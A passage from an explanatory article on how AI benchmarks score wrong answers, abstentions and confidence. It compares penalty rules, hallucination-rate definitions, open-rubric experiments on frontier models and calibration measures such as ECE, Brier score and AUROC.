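| o1-preview | 42.7% | 48.1% | 9.2% | 18.7 | −5.4 | −53.5 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% | 7.8 | −22.6 | −83.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 36.1% | 35.0% | 10.9 | −7.2 | −43.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 23.5% | 36.9% | 39.6% | 5.1 | −13.4 | −50.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.6% | 90.5% | 0.9% | −36.7 | −81.9 | −172.4 |
| o1-mini | 8.1% | 63.4% | 28.5% | −23.6 | −55.3 | −118.7 |
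| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.7% | 19.3% | 75.0% | −4.0 | −13.6 | −32.9 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1% | 19.6% | 75.3% | −4.7 | −14.5 | −34.1 |
| Always abstain | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4o has the second-highest accuracy but comes sixth at L = 1, behind Claude 3 Haiku, which attempted only a quarter of the questions. At L = 2, the top two models are correct about 5% of the time, and a model that never answered would beat all eight. A single harsh penalty on a test that the models mostly fail therefore mainly rewards not answering. The sweep shows this effect, since four models beat the baseline at L = 0.5 and none do at L = 1.

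Ravikumar suggests that benchmarks introduce the new figures as secondary metrics, and make them primary only after showing that they change rankings in ways that matter. Old accuracy scores would not be comparable with the new ones, and somebody would have to label the unanswerable questions. Requiring a set format for abstaining could also bias the results, because companies can train their own models to use it, while evaluators usually test open models with a fixed prompt. The benchmark would need instructions that draw out abstentions from any model.

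### Does honesty training make the change unnecessary?

Developers have already improved abstention through post-training, without any change to the main benchmarks. Ravikumar considers this the strongest objection to the claim that better scoring is necessary. OpenAI's own comparison supports the objection, since GPT-5-thinking-mini abstained far more often than o4-mini while most leaderboards still gave no credit for abstaining.

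Ravikumar replies that such training narrows the gap without closing it. The evidence includes AbstentionBench, a collection of tests on which training for reasoning made abstention worse. In another study Ravikumar cites, a form of preference training reduced made-up uses of software tools, but only by making the model less useful. Ravikumar also conjectures that honesty training works where a model can detect its own uncertainty and fails where it is wrongly confident that it has the answer. Ravikumar would accept that new scoring is a useful addition to training, rather than a precondition for closing the gap, if post-training alone brought errors below 10% on a benchmark of questions that are unanswerable in the circumstances.

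The conjecture is plausible but untested, and new scoring would not obviously solve the problem it describes. A model that is wrongly certain will answer under any moderate penalty. The penalty could help only indirectly, by favouring developers whose models make fewer such mistakes. The claim that reform is necessary is therefore weaker than the case for publishing the three counts. GPT-5-thinking-mini had lower accuracy than its predecessor, so without those counts nobody outside OpenAI could have seen that it had improved.

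### How AA-Omniscience and FACTS score abstention

Two benchmarks from late 2025 already report abstention, but they treat it differently. AA-Omniscience has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software engineering. Models answer from memory, without tools. The instructions say that admitting ignorance is better than answering wrongly, but they don't state the penalty for a wrong answer. The main score is correct answers minus wrong ones, as a percentage of all questions. This is the L = 1 rule, with a threshold of 50%. Partial answers and abstentions both earn zero.

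At launch, Grok 4 and GPT-5 (at its high reasoning setting) had the highest accuracy, both at 39%. Based on the error figures that Jackson and colleagues report, Grok 4 scored about 0 and GPT-5 about −10, because GPT-5 gave more wrong answers. Claude 4.1 Opus answered only 36% of questions correctly but had the highest score, 4.8.

A model that never answered would have come fourth out of 36. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but point out that no model came close to doing this, since even the one that declined most often attempted 42% of the questions. They suggest that a future version could deduct half a point for each error. A model that answered everything and was right half the time would then score 25 instead of 0.

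FACTS averages accuracy over four tests for its headline score and reports abstention only in the detailed results, as the "hedging rate". The test closest to SimpleQA has 2,104 questions that models answer from memory. OpenAI's o3 model was right on 57.0% and abstained on 1.9%, while GPT-5 was right on 55.7% and abstained on 13.3%. GPT-5 was right on a larger share of the questions it attempted, 64.3% compared with 58.2% for o3. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses L points, GPT-5 scores higher than o3 once L exceeds about 0.13.

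Abstention rates depend on the questions as well as the model. For one FACTS test, Cheng and colleagues kept only questions that five open models had all got wrong, so models have more reason to abstain on it than on a typical set of questions. GPT-5 mini abstained on 67.6% of these questions, compared with 22.5% on another FACTS test that allows web search.

FACTS also reports F1, the harmonic mean of accuracy on all questions and accuracy on attempted questions. F1 is lenient towards guessing, because one more attempt raises a model's expected F1 whenever the chance of being right is more than half its current F1. GPT-5 mini has an F1 of 24.2%, so it would gain from any guess with more than about a 12% chance of success. The threshold can never exceed 50%, however harmful errors are in practice.

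The choice between F1 and a net score can change which model looks better. Gemini 2.5 Flash has a higher F1 than GPT-5 mini (31.4% against 24.2%), but it answered about 64% of questions incorrectly, compared with about 16% for GPT-5 mini. With L = 1, the net score is about 0 for GPT-5 mini and about −34 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. An evaluator who expects errors to be very harmful should not rely on F1.

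### Why "hallucination rate" needs a denominator

Developers often report a "hallucination rate", and the term has at least three meanings. OpenAI's comparison uses it for wrong answers as a share of all questions. Others divide by the questions attempted. Artificial Analysis divides by every question that the model did not get right, including partial answers and abstentions. The two OpenAI models come out as follows on SimpleQA, which has no partial grade:

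| Wrong answers as a share of | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 26% | 75% |
| Questions attempted | 54% | 76% |
| Questions not answered correctly | 33% | 99% |

Each version measures something different. Dividing by all questions shows how often a user will get a wrong answer. Dividing by attempts shows how far to trust an answer the model gives. Artificial Analysis's method shows how the model behaves when it cannot produce the right answer, but not how often that happens.

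For this reason the Artificial Analysis rate is easy to misread. The earlier version of its leaderboard listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, with the lowest rate, 1%. A model that knows little can achieve this by declining to answer almost every question. By contrast, *Behold Mythos!*, another DeepLearning.AI article, reports that Claude Fable 5 had the best accuracy and the best overall score but ranked 15th for avoiding hallucinations.

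The hallucination rate can even rise while wrong answers become rarer. Claude 4.1 Opus, the leader in November 2025, was right on 36% of questions and wrong on about 31%, for a hallucination rate of roughly 49%. On the same version of the leaderboard, Claude Fable 5.1 was later right on 67% and wrong on about 24%, for a rate of around 73%. Fable 5.1 gave fewer wrong answers overall, but when it did not answer correctly, it was more likely to give a wrong answer than to decline or give a partial answer.

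### What the latest models score

Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower on the current version than before. As of early December 2026, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranks Claude Fable 5.2, at its maximum setting, first, with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67. The difference between the two figures implies that it was wrong on about 12% of questions, and it gave a partial answer or abstained on the remaining 9%. Its entry is labeled "Default Fallback", which means another model may have answered the questions that Fable's safeguards blocked.

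These are very large gains over the table's top score of 4.8 a year earlier, but they came mainly from more correct answers. Between Claude 4.1 Opus and Fable 5.1, correct answers rose by 31 percentage points, while wrong answers fell by only about 7. The share of partial answers and abstentions fell from about 33% to 9%. This fits Ravikumar's conjecture that the questions a strong model still misses are mostly ones on which its confidence is high, though two models from one developer are too little evidence to settle the matter.

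Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates on the current version, both at 4%. Readers also need the models' accuracy to interpret these rates. A model that answered 60% of all questions correctly and 1.6% incorrectly would have a 4% rate, but so would a model of little use that answered 5% correctly and 3.8% incorrectly.

The benchmark is also one of the nine tests in Artificial Analysis' main index, a more general ranking, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. OpenAI argued in 2025 that separate hallucination tests would achieve little while the main scoreboards rewarded guessing. Developers competing on this index now lose points for wrong answers, but only on this one test.

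### What recent system cards disclose

Anthropic's 2026 system cards include results on wrong answers and abstentions. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the April card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic graded answers as correct, incorrect or uncertain and used correct minus incorrect as its main measure. On 100Q-Hard, an internal set of difficult questions, the model was correct on 60.1% and uncertain on 12.9%, which leaves 27.0% incorrect and a net score of about 33. On these questions, the model scores higher than it would by always abstaining until the threshold reaches 69%.

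A later card shows why the net score should not appear alone. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without tools. It gives more correct answers and more incorrect ones, and these almost cancel out, leaving its net score slightly lower. Mythos 5.1 would look like an improvement on plain accuracy, but on these questions it is worse for a customer who thinks an error does twice as much harm as a correct answer does good.

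Anthropic also disclosed a problem that none of these counts can detect. In the card for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July 2026, it reported "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. If such an answer happens to be right, the grader marks it correct, and the results don't distinguish it from a fact the model knew.

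## Telling the model how wrong answers are scored

AA-Omniscience deducts points for wrong answers without stating the penalty in the prompt. Kalai and colleagues propose putting the scoring rule next to the question in the prompt. They call such a question an open rubric. A model can then adjust how often it abstains, much as students guess more freely when an exam has no penalty for errors.

### Why the size of the penalty belongs in the prompt

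A model with a 60% chance of being right should answer if an error loses 1 point (a confidence threshold of 50%) and abstain if it loses 3 (a threshold of 75%). If the prompt omits the penalty, the model has no basis for choosing between these thresholds. A model that abstains often may then score higher or lower than one that rarely abstains, depending on which model's default behavior happens to suit the penalty the evaluator chose.

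OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, ranks a correct answer first, no answer second and a wrong answer last, but assigns them no numerical scores. A model would therefore have to estimate the harm of each error itself. In Kalai and colleagues' examples, making up an acronym's expansion does less harm than making up an elevator's capacity limit.

An evaluator can state the rule as a penalty for errors or as a reward for abstaining. For a threshold of 75%, the points are:

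| | Penalty wording | Reward wording |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 |
| Abstained | 0 | 0.75 |
| Wrong | −3 | 0 |

If a model has a 60% chance of being right, answering scores −0.6 on average under the penalty wording and 0.6 under the reward wording. Abstaining scores higher in both cases.

For any threshold t, the reward version of the score is

s = g + t × a

where g is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and a is 1 for an abstention and 0 otherwise. Subtracting t and dividing by 1 − t gives the penalty version, in which an error costs L = t / (1 − t). The experiment below used the reward wording, which Kalai and colleagues consider simpler to understand. A small check with the penalty wording suggested similar performance.

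Readers need to know which scale a report uses, because when the threshold is high, the same gap looks much smaller on the reward scale than on the penalty scale. At a threshold of 90%, a lead of 0.01 on the reward scale is a lead of 0.1 on the penalty scale. The scores below use the penalty scale, on which always abstaining earns zero.

### How the main benchmarks treat "I don't know"

To support their case for changing the main benchmarks, Kalai and colleagues looked at the ten benchmarks used by four influential leaderboards in mid-2025. Nine gave essentially no credit for "I don't know". These nine included GPQA, the programming benchmark SWE-bench, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions from dozens of fields.

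The exception was WildBench, which grades replies to real users' requests on a 10-point scale and gives a little credit for admitting ignorance. Under its instructions, such a reply might earn 3 or 4 points because it is unhelpful, while a "fair" answer with factual errors could earn 5 or 6.

The survey is now more than a year old, and one of the four leaderboards has stopped updating.

### An experiment with four frontier models

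In February 2026 Kalai and colleagues tested whether an open rubric would give developers a reason to adopt a safeguard against wrong answers. With this safeguard, described earlier, a model answers each question twice and abstains if its answers are inconsistent. They tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA.

Three of the four authors have worked at OpenAI, which makes GPT-5. This connection is less of a concern because the experiment compares each model with itself and the code is public.

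In each cell of the table, the first score is for the model alone and the second is for the model with the safeguard.

| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Penalty of 1, not stated | No penalty, stated | Penalty of 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
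| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The safeguard lowers every model's plain accuracy by 3 to 13 percentage points. But judging from the first two columns, it also cut GPT-5's wrong answers from 44% of questions to 14%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 28% to 9%. Under open rubrics, the safeguard raises every score, including the one with no penalty.

Two details weaken the case for stating the rule. First, the safeguard also scores better in the second column, where the models had no information about the penalty, so a hidden penalty would also give developers a reason to adopt it. Second, the "no penalty, stated" column tests a different safeguard, in which the model picks the better of its two answers because the prompt forbids abstaining. That result shows that a developer can use a second attempt to improve accuracy when wrong answers aren't penalized,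 but not that the abstaining safeguard stops reducing accuracy.

Stating the rule helps even without the safeguard. With a penalty of 1, every model scored higher when the prompt included the penalty, and Grok 4 rose from 0.02 to 0.22. Stating the rule also separates a model's knowledge from its tendency to guess. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 37% of questions correctly with no rule and 46% when instructed never to abstain, so the usual accuracy score had understated its knowledge.

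The same effect reversed the order of two smaller OpenAI models. With no rule, GPT-5-mini was right on 16.0% of questions and o4-mini on 20.6%, because GPT-5-mini declined 63.2% of them. Under a rule against abstaining, GPT-5-mini declined only 1.5% and came out ahead, with 21.8% against 20.2%. (Kalai and colleagues ran these tests themselves, so the figures differ from the ones OpenAI published.)

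### All four fell below zero at high penalties

Kalai and colleagues also tried thresholds of 75% and 90%, which correspond to penalties of 3 and 9. The models generally abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough. Without the safeguard, all four scored below the always-abstain baseline at both thresholds:

| Model | Threshold 75% (penalty 3) | Threshold 90% (penalty 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.05 | −1.50 |
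| GPT-5 | −0.31 | −1.34 |
| Grok 4 | −0.17 | −1.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.20 | −1.01 |

Gemini 3 Pro had the best score at penalties of 0, 1 and 3 and the worst at 9. Claude Opus 4.5 had the worst score at 0 and 1 and the best at 9. A report that used only one penalty would have hidden this reversal. All four models now have successors, so the figures are better evidence about the method than about current products.

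### Other tests found less response to the penalty

Other researchers have told models the penalty for wrong answers and seen little change in behavior. Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, gave multiple-choice questions to models from 2024 and told them the points for each outcome. In one condition a correct answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so declining was always the best choice. On GPQA the models declined only 6% to 42% of the questions. When the researchers replaced the questions with a pure gamble for the same points, the models declined 93% to 99% of the time. The models could work out the odds, but mostly did not when they also had a question to answer.

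*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, with penalties for wrong answers ranging from 0.1 to 100. The models' abstention rates hardly changed with the penalty, even on Humanity's Last Exam, where most of their answers were wrong. Also telling the models to abstain when they weren't confident enough made almost no difference.

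These results seem to conflict with the rise in abstention that Kalai and colleagues saw, and the prompts may explain part of the difference. Wang and colleagues told the models the point values but not the threshold, so the models had to calculate it. Their prompt also asked for a "best answer", which may have encouraged guessing. The two studies also used different models and questions, so their results can't show how much the wording mattered.

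### Moon's test of twelve open checkpoints

Dongsun Moon, an independent researcher, varied the wording and the threshold separately in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (November 2026). Moon tested twelve checkpoints from three stages of post-training in each of four small open models: OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3. The models have 3 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Moon compared the wordings on 500 short factual questions.

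When Moon used the rule from Kalai and colleagues with a threshold of 75%, the checkpoints abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised this to 91%. A higher threshold should make models abstain more, but raising it from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 5.5 percentage points without the line and by less than one point with it.

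Other changes of wording also had large effects, although the threshold was 75% in every prompt that stated one:

| Wording of the prompt | Average abstention rate |
|---|---|
| No rule | 4% |
| The rule from Kalai and colleagues | 20% |
| The same rule, with a request for a short reply | 9% |
| The same rule, with the "I abstain" line | 91% |
| A penalty of 3 points for errors | 24% |
| A reward of 0.75 points for "I don't know" | 35% |
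| An instruction to answer only if more than 75% sure | 10% |
| Permission to say "I don't know", with no threshold | 55% |

The models abstained just as much at an easier threshold, so an evaluator who saw only the 91% might wrongly conclude that they were being careful because the threshold was demanding. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026), which used multiple-choice questions with the correct option removed, had a similar result. Moon summarizes it as finding that an instruction to abstain had a larger effect than the size of the penalty.

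The flat 91% has a more charitable reading. A model that gives nearly all its answers less than a 50% chance of being right should abstain at every threshold from 50% up. OLMo 3's final version may be such a model. With the "I abstain" line and a 50% threshold, it declined 483 of 500 questions, and it got only 32% of those right when the prompt forbade abstaining. Abstention was also already so high that it had little room to rise.

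Without the line, some models declined questions at one threshold but answered them at a stricter one, which this reading cannot explain. A model whose confidence in an answer stays the same should never do this. On average, the checkpoints reversed themselves on 13.5% of questions, and the worst did so on 40%. Moon notes that the stated threshold might change a model's confidence, and that some reversals could be noise.

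### The three quantities

Moon argues that an evaluation with a stated scoring rule should report three quantities, because a model can do well on one and fail on another.

The abstention rate shows whether the model treats abstaining as an available reply. A rate near zero at a 90% threshold is a warning sign if the model also makes many errors.

If a model applies the threshold stated in the prompt, its coverage should fall or stay level as the threshold rises, and reversals should be rare. In a more direct test on 50 questions, Moon showed each model its own answer, told it the probability that the answer was correct, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. A model told "80%" should give the answer at a threshold of 50% and withhold it at 90%. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the twelve checkpoints averaged 0.037.

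Moon tested whether models decline the right questions. Moon forbade abstention to get an answer to every question, then compared the questions each model had declined with an equal number on which it gave its own answer the lowest chance of being correct. A model was choosing badly if it could correctly answer more of the questions it had declined than of the low-confidence ones. The results were fragile, changing with the checkpoint, the treatment of answers that differed between prompts, and the grader.

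The choice of grader affects how many abstentions are counted, because models often abstain without saying so plainly. A language model grader counted many replies as abstentions even though their first sentence contained no phrase such as "I don't know". A program that searched the first sentence for such phrases found almost no abstentions in three of the four model families. A report should therefore include the rule used to recognize an abstention.

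The study's main limit is that it covers only small open models and short factual questions. The largest models in Moon's additional tests had only 32 billion parameters, and in three families the larger model responded more to the threshold when the prompt supplied the probability. On a related set of 200 questions, none of the four finished small models abstained detectably more at a 90% threshold than at 75%, whereas the frontier models in the Nature experiment generally did abstain more at higher thresholds. The study is therefore weak evidence that today's best models ignore thresholds, though it is good evidence that an abstention rate alone cannot show whether a given model does.

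### Training the model, or applying the threshold in software

Developers could train models to follow stated thresholds, but early attempts have had mixed results. Moon trained OLMo 3 on prompts with thresholds of 50% and 90%. The trained model answered 31% of questions at the 50% threshold but only 17% at 30%, though it should have answered more at the lower threshold. Asking for a short reply raised the share it answered at the 75% threshold from 1% to more than 90%. After training on four thresholds instead of two, the model answered steadily fewer questions as the threshold rose, but asking for a short reply still made it stop abstaining.

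Alternatively, the model can answer everything, and a separate program can withhold any answer whose estimated chance of being right is below the threshold. Wang and colleagues did this, using the percentages their models stated as the estimates. On Humanity's Last Exam, at penalties of 10 or more, every model's score improved, but all ten models still scored lower than they would have by always abstaining.

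*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on one open model, Qwen3-14B. Reinforcement learning with stated thresholds brought no consistent gain. A separately trained selector, which estimates whether each answer is correct, did better than a simpler filter based on the original model's own estimate. On one set of trivia questions, the selector raised coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the share of given answers that were wrong from 23.0% to 14.5%. On a second set, it still scored lower than abstaining on every question would have.

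Moon found a similar problem with a filter that was tuned on one set of questions and let through too many wrong answers on another. On the second set, it did worse than the "I abstain" line at a threshold of 75%. A developer who uses a filter should list it in the provenance record, say which questions it was tuned on, and state that the scores are for the model and filter together.

### Users rarely state a threshold

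Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that tests without a stated rule are closer to ordinary use, since people seldom give a confidence threshold when they ask a question. A model can behave very differently in the two settings. GPT-5-mini declined most questions when the prompt stated no rule and almost none when the prompt forbade abstaining.

This objection is weaker for businesses. The insurer in the earlier example could put a threshold in its system prompt, and an open-rubric test with the same wording would measure the product as its staff use it. For a general chatbot, a report needs both open-rubric results, which show whether the model can adjust its caution on request, and results from a run with no rule, which show how cautious it is by default.

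Kalai and colleagues suggest that a test with no stated scoring rule could also measure whether a model adjusts its caution to the stakes without being told them, for example by being more careful about an elevator's capacity than about an acronym. Evaluators would first have to agree on how much harm each error does.

### What to report

The report should include the full prompt, with any line about the format of the reply, because a single line can change the abstention rate more than the threshold does. It should give results for several thresholds and for a run with no rule. It should also show whether the model's decisions follow the threshold. The insurer's results for Model A might look like this, again with invented figures for 1,000 questions:

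| Threshold in the prompt | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Score per question | Declined questions it gets right when it must answer | Questions answered after declining at a lower threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 100 | 0 | – | – | – |
| 50% | 840 | 10 | 150 | 0.83 | 40% | – |
| 75% | 827 | 3 | 170 | 0.82 | 43% | 2 |
| 90% | 815 | 1 | 184 | 0.81 | 46% | 3 |

When the threshold rises from 50% to 75%, Model A withholds 13 more correct answers and 7 more wrong ones. About 65% of the newly withheld answers would therefore have been right, which is between the two thresholds, as it should be. If the model were responding only to the wording, the three rows with a threshold would be almost identical. The insurer should also repeat one row with a paraphrase of the rule, since a large change in abstention would mean the figures hold only for the original wording.

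## Measuring whether a model's confidence can be trusted

An open rubric tests only the decision to answer or abstain. To measure calibration, an evaluator needs a confidence figure for every answer. The evaluator chooses a source for that figure, collects it with the answer, grades the answer, computes the measures (the easy step), and reports them in enough detail for someone else to reproduce them.

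### Three confidence signals

A language model writes one token at a time and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. On a multiple-choice question, the evaluator can take the probability of the letter the model chose. For a longer answer y to a question x, the evaluator multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens:

p(y | x) = ∏ p(token t | x and the tokens before t)

If an answer's confidence score is the product of its token probabilities, ten tokens at 0.9 each give 0.35, so a long answer can look doubtful just because it is long. Evaluators often correct for this by taking the T-th root of the product, where T is the number of tokens, which gives 0.9 again in this example. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that the model produces token probabilities without being asked for them. But many companies do not show them to their customers.

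Anyone can ask any model to state its confidence as a percentage. But the model generates that percentage as text, so the number may reflect the wording of the request as well as the model's uncertainty. People and other programs rarely have access to the probabilities behind the text, so they see the stated percentage instead.

The remaining signal is agreement between samples. The evaluator asks the same question several times and uses the share of replies that match the most common answer as the model's confidence. This takes more compute, and it only works if the evaluator can tell whether two answers match. It also fails when a model makes the same mistake every time, because the model then looks certain.

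Checking whether a model's answers agree can reveal inconsistency that a single answer doesn't show. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on questions that most people find simple. The top five got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt, but averaged only 85.8% when they had to succeed every time across repeated attempts and closely related versions of a question.

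The signals can differ widely for the same model. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) compared stated confidence with token probabilities in small open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. On MMLU-Pro, a hard benchmark with ten options per question, the five main models answered only 16% to 29% of questions correctly. Their stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy, and 25 to 60 points above their token probabilities on the same questions. On four easier benchmarks, neither signal was consistently better calibrated. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite studies of other models in which stated confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities, and post-training may account for some of the difference.

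An evaluator should therefore test the confidence signal that the product will use. If the insurer's staff will see a percentage next to each answer, the evaluator should test that percentage, because well-calibrated token probabilities don't show that it can be trusted.

### Collecting the figures and grading the answers

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) use a typical prompt in *ConfidenceBench*, a test of stated confidence. They ask the model for a letter from A to D and a probability from 0 to 100, and explain that 25 means a random guess. Other evaluators ask for the answer first and the confidence in a follow-up message, or use separate prompts for different signals.

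A model may change its answer when token probabilities and stated confidence are collected with separate prompts. Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, used separate prompts, and the two answers matched only 73% of the time on questions in African languages. Each confidence figure therefore has to stay with the answer it came with. Grimbly also asked each question several times with the options in different positions, since some models favor a particular letter.

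Grading errors can look like calibration errors. Karmakar and Chatterjee found a grading error in their own software, which accepted an answer only if the letter came at the start of the reply or of its last line. When they asked models to reason step by step on a set of science questions, accuracy appeared to fall from 71–90% to 10–20% because the models had put the letter in the middle of a sentence. A better search of the same replies recovered about 94% of the lost accuracy. Under the original rule, a confident model would have looked very overconfident. Princeton University found the same effect from wrong entries in an answer key.

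### Three measures and a worked example

Suppose a model gives 100 answers. It states 0.95 confidence for 60 of them and gets 45 right, which is 75%. It states 0.60 for the other 40 and gets 24 right, which is 60%. Its overall accuracy is 69%.

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into groups, called bins, with similar confidence. It then averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, giving larger bins more weight:

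ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. The example gives 0.6 × |0.75 − 0.95| + 0.4 × |0.60 − 0.60| = 0.12.

The Brier score needs no bins. For each answer, the evaluator subtracts the outcome y (1 if right, 0 if wrong) from the stated probability p, squares the result, and averages the squares:

Brier = (1 / N) × Σ (p − y)²

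A right answer at 0.95 confidence adds 0.0025 to the sum, and a wrong one adds 0.9025. At 0.60 confidence, a right answer adds 0.16 and a wrong one adds 0.36. The total is 45 × 0.0025 + 15 × 0.9025 + 24 × 0.16 + 16 × 0.36 = 23.25. Dividing by the 100 answers gives a score of 0.2325, where lower is better.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. The evaluator pairs every right answer with every wrong one:

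AUROC = (pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence + ½ × ties) / all pairs

The AUROC is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one. The example has 69 × 31 = 2,139 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 45 × 16 = 720 of them, and 1,059 are ties, which each count as half. The AUROC is therefore (720 + 529.5) / 2,139, or about 0.58.

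Now compare this model with two others that give the same 100 answers but state different confidence:

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 for 60 answers, 0.60 for 40 | 0.12 | 0.2325 | 0.58 |
| 0.69 for every answer | 0 | 0.2139 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 for 60 answers, 0.60 for 40 | 0 | 0.2085 | 0.58 |

The second model has a perfect ECE even though its single confidence figure can't be used to tell which answers are wrong. The absolute value in ECE also hides whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, so a report should also give the average confidence minus the accuracy. In the original example, this is 0.81 − 0.69 = +0.12, which indicates overconfidence.

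The Brier score rewards both calibration and ranking. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a model gets its best expected score by stating its true belief. When every answer in a bin has the same stated confidence, the score splits into three parts:

Brier = a(1 − a) + Σ (n_b / N)(confidence_b − accuracy_b)² − Σ (n_b / N)(accuracy_b − a)²

Here a is the overall accuracy. For the original model, the score is 0.2139 + 0.0240 − 0.0054 = 0.2325. Most of this comes from the first term, which depends only on how many answers were right. A model that is right only 10% of the time and always states 0.10 scores 0.09, better than anything in the table. Brier scores are therefore comparable only between models tested on the same questions. A useful reference point is the score a model would get by always stating its own accuracy, which is 0.2139 in this example. The original model's score is worse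 than that because overconfidence raised it by more than the model's ranking lowered it.

AUROC ignores the values of the confidence figures, so it is the same whether a model states 0.95 or 0.75 for the same 60 answers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense therefore consider it less useful for deployment, but the ranking is enough for some uses, such as when an insurer wants people to check the least certain tenth of a model's answers. An evaluator can also correct badly scaled figures afterwards through recalibration, which uses past results to learn that this model's "95%" answers are right 75% of the time. Recalibration turns the first row of the table into the third. It cannot put two answers in a better order, so a poor AUROC is harder to fix than a poor ECE.

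Readers should also check how a paper defines its terms and scores. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) uses "calibration" to mean ranking, which other papers call discrimination. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report 1 minus ECE and 1 minus the Brier score, so higher is better.

### How measurement choices change the result

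ECE depends on how answers are grouped into bins. Suppose the model in the example had got 32 of its 40 less confident answers right instead of 24. It would be 20 points underconfident on those answers and 20 points overconfident on the rest, for an ECE of 0.20. If both groups were in one wide bin, the errors would mostly cancel and the ECE would be 0.04. Among published studies, ConfidenceBench uses ten bins of equal width, while Grimbly uses fifteen with equal numbers of answers. Publishing the confidence and grade for each question lets readers recompute ECE with any bins they like.

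An evaluator who takes confidence from token probabilities also has to choose whether to count all tokens or only the answer letters. If a model gives the letter B a probability of 0.40, the other letters 0.10 in total, and words such as "The" the remaining 0.50, its confidence in B is 0.40 counting all tokens, or 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80 counting only the letters. Karmakar and Chatterjee calculated ECE both ways for 125 combinations of model, benchmark and prompt. The results differed by 0.149 on average, and in the most extreme case one method gave 0.891 and the other 0.066. Part of the difference arose because their software used one rule to identify the answer when measuring confidence and another when grading. With a single rule, the average difference was still 0.114.

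Prompt wording affects accuracy and therefore calibration. Karmakar and Chatterjee found that moving the instruction away from the text lowered accuracy by 6 to 47 percentage points for all five main models on two short-text classification benchmarks, but made little difference on longer reasoning questions. They also asked for confidence both as a decimal and as a percentage. The models were overconfident on MMLU-Pro either way, but by different amounts, so Karmakar and Chatterjee recommend testing at least two wordings.

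Models don't always give a confidence figure when asked for one. Under one prompt, Karmakar and Chatterjee could extract a figure from only 0.2% of Mistral-7B's replies on a benchmark of film reviews. Other prompts worked much better with the same model, so an average over all prompts would have hidden the failure. Karmakar and Chatterjee excluded any setup with fewer than 80% usable replies from their calibration averages.

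Leaving unusable replies out of the score can favor models that refuse the hardest questions. To avoid this, ffrench-Constant and colleagues replace each unusable reply with a random answer at 25% confidence. Such a reply gets a Brier score of 0.1875 on average, which worsens a good model's average score and improves a bad one's. Most of the unusable replies to one type of question were refusals to reproduce copyrighted text, and scoring these safety refusals as honest guesses misdescribes them. Whichever rule it follows, a report should give the number of unusable replies and the reasons for them.

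Abstentions cause a similar problem when evaluators compare models. If the model in the worked example declines the 40 questions it is less confident about, its ECE worsens from 0.12 to 0.20 and its Brier score improves from 0.2325 to 0.2275, although its knowledge and confidence have not changed. Evaluators can compare two models fairly on the questions that both attempted, or require both to answer everything in a separate run. They can also plot each model's error rate against its coverage, starting with its most confident answers.

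### Results from ConfidenceBench

ConfidenceBench tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in 2026. Its 200 private multiple-choice questions are divided equally among spatial reasoning, exact calculation, recalling specific words from books, and facts the model could not know, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Each model answered every question three times.

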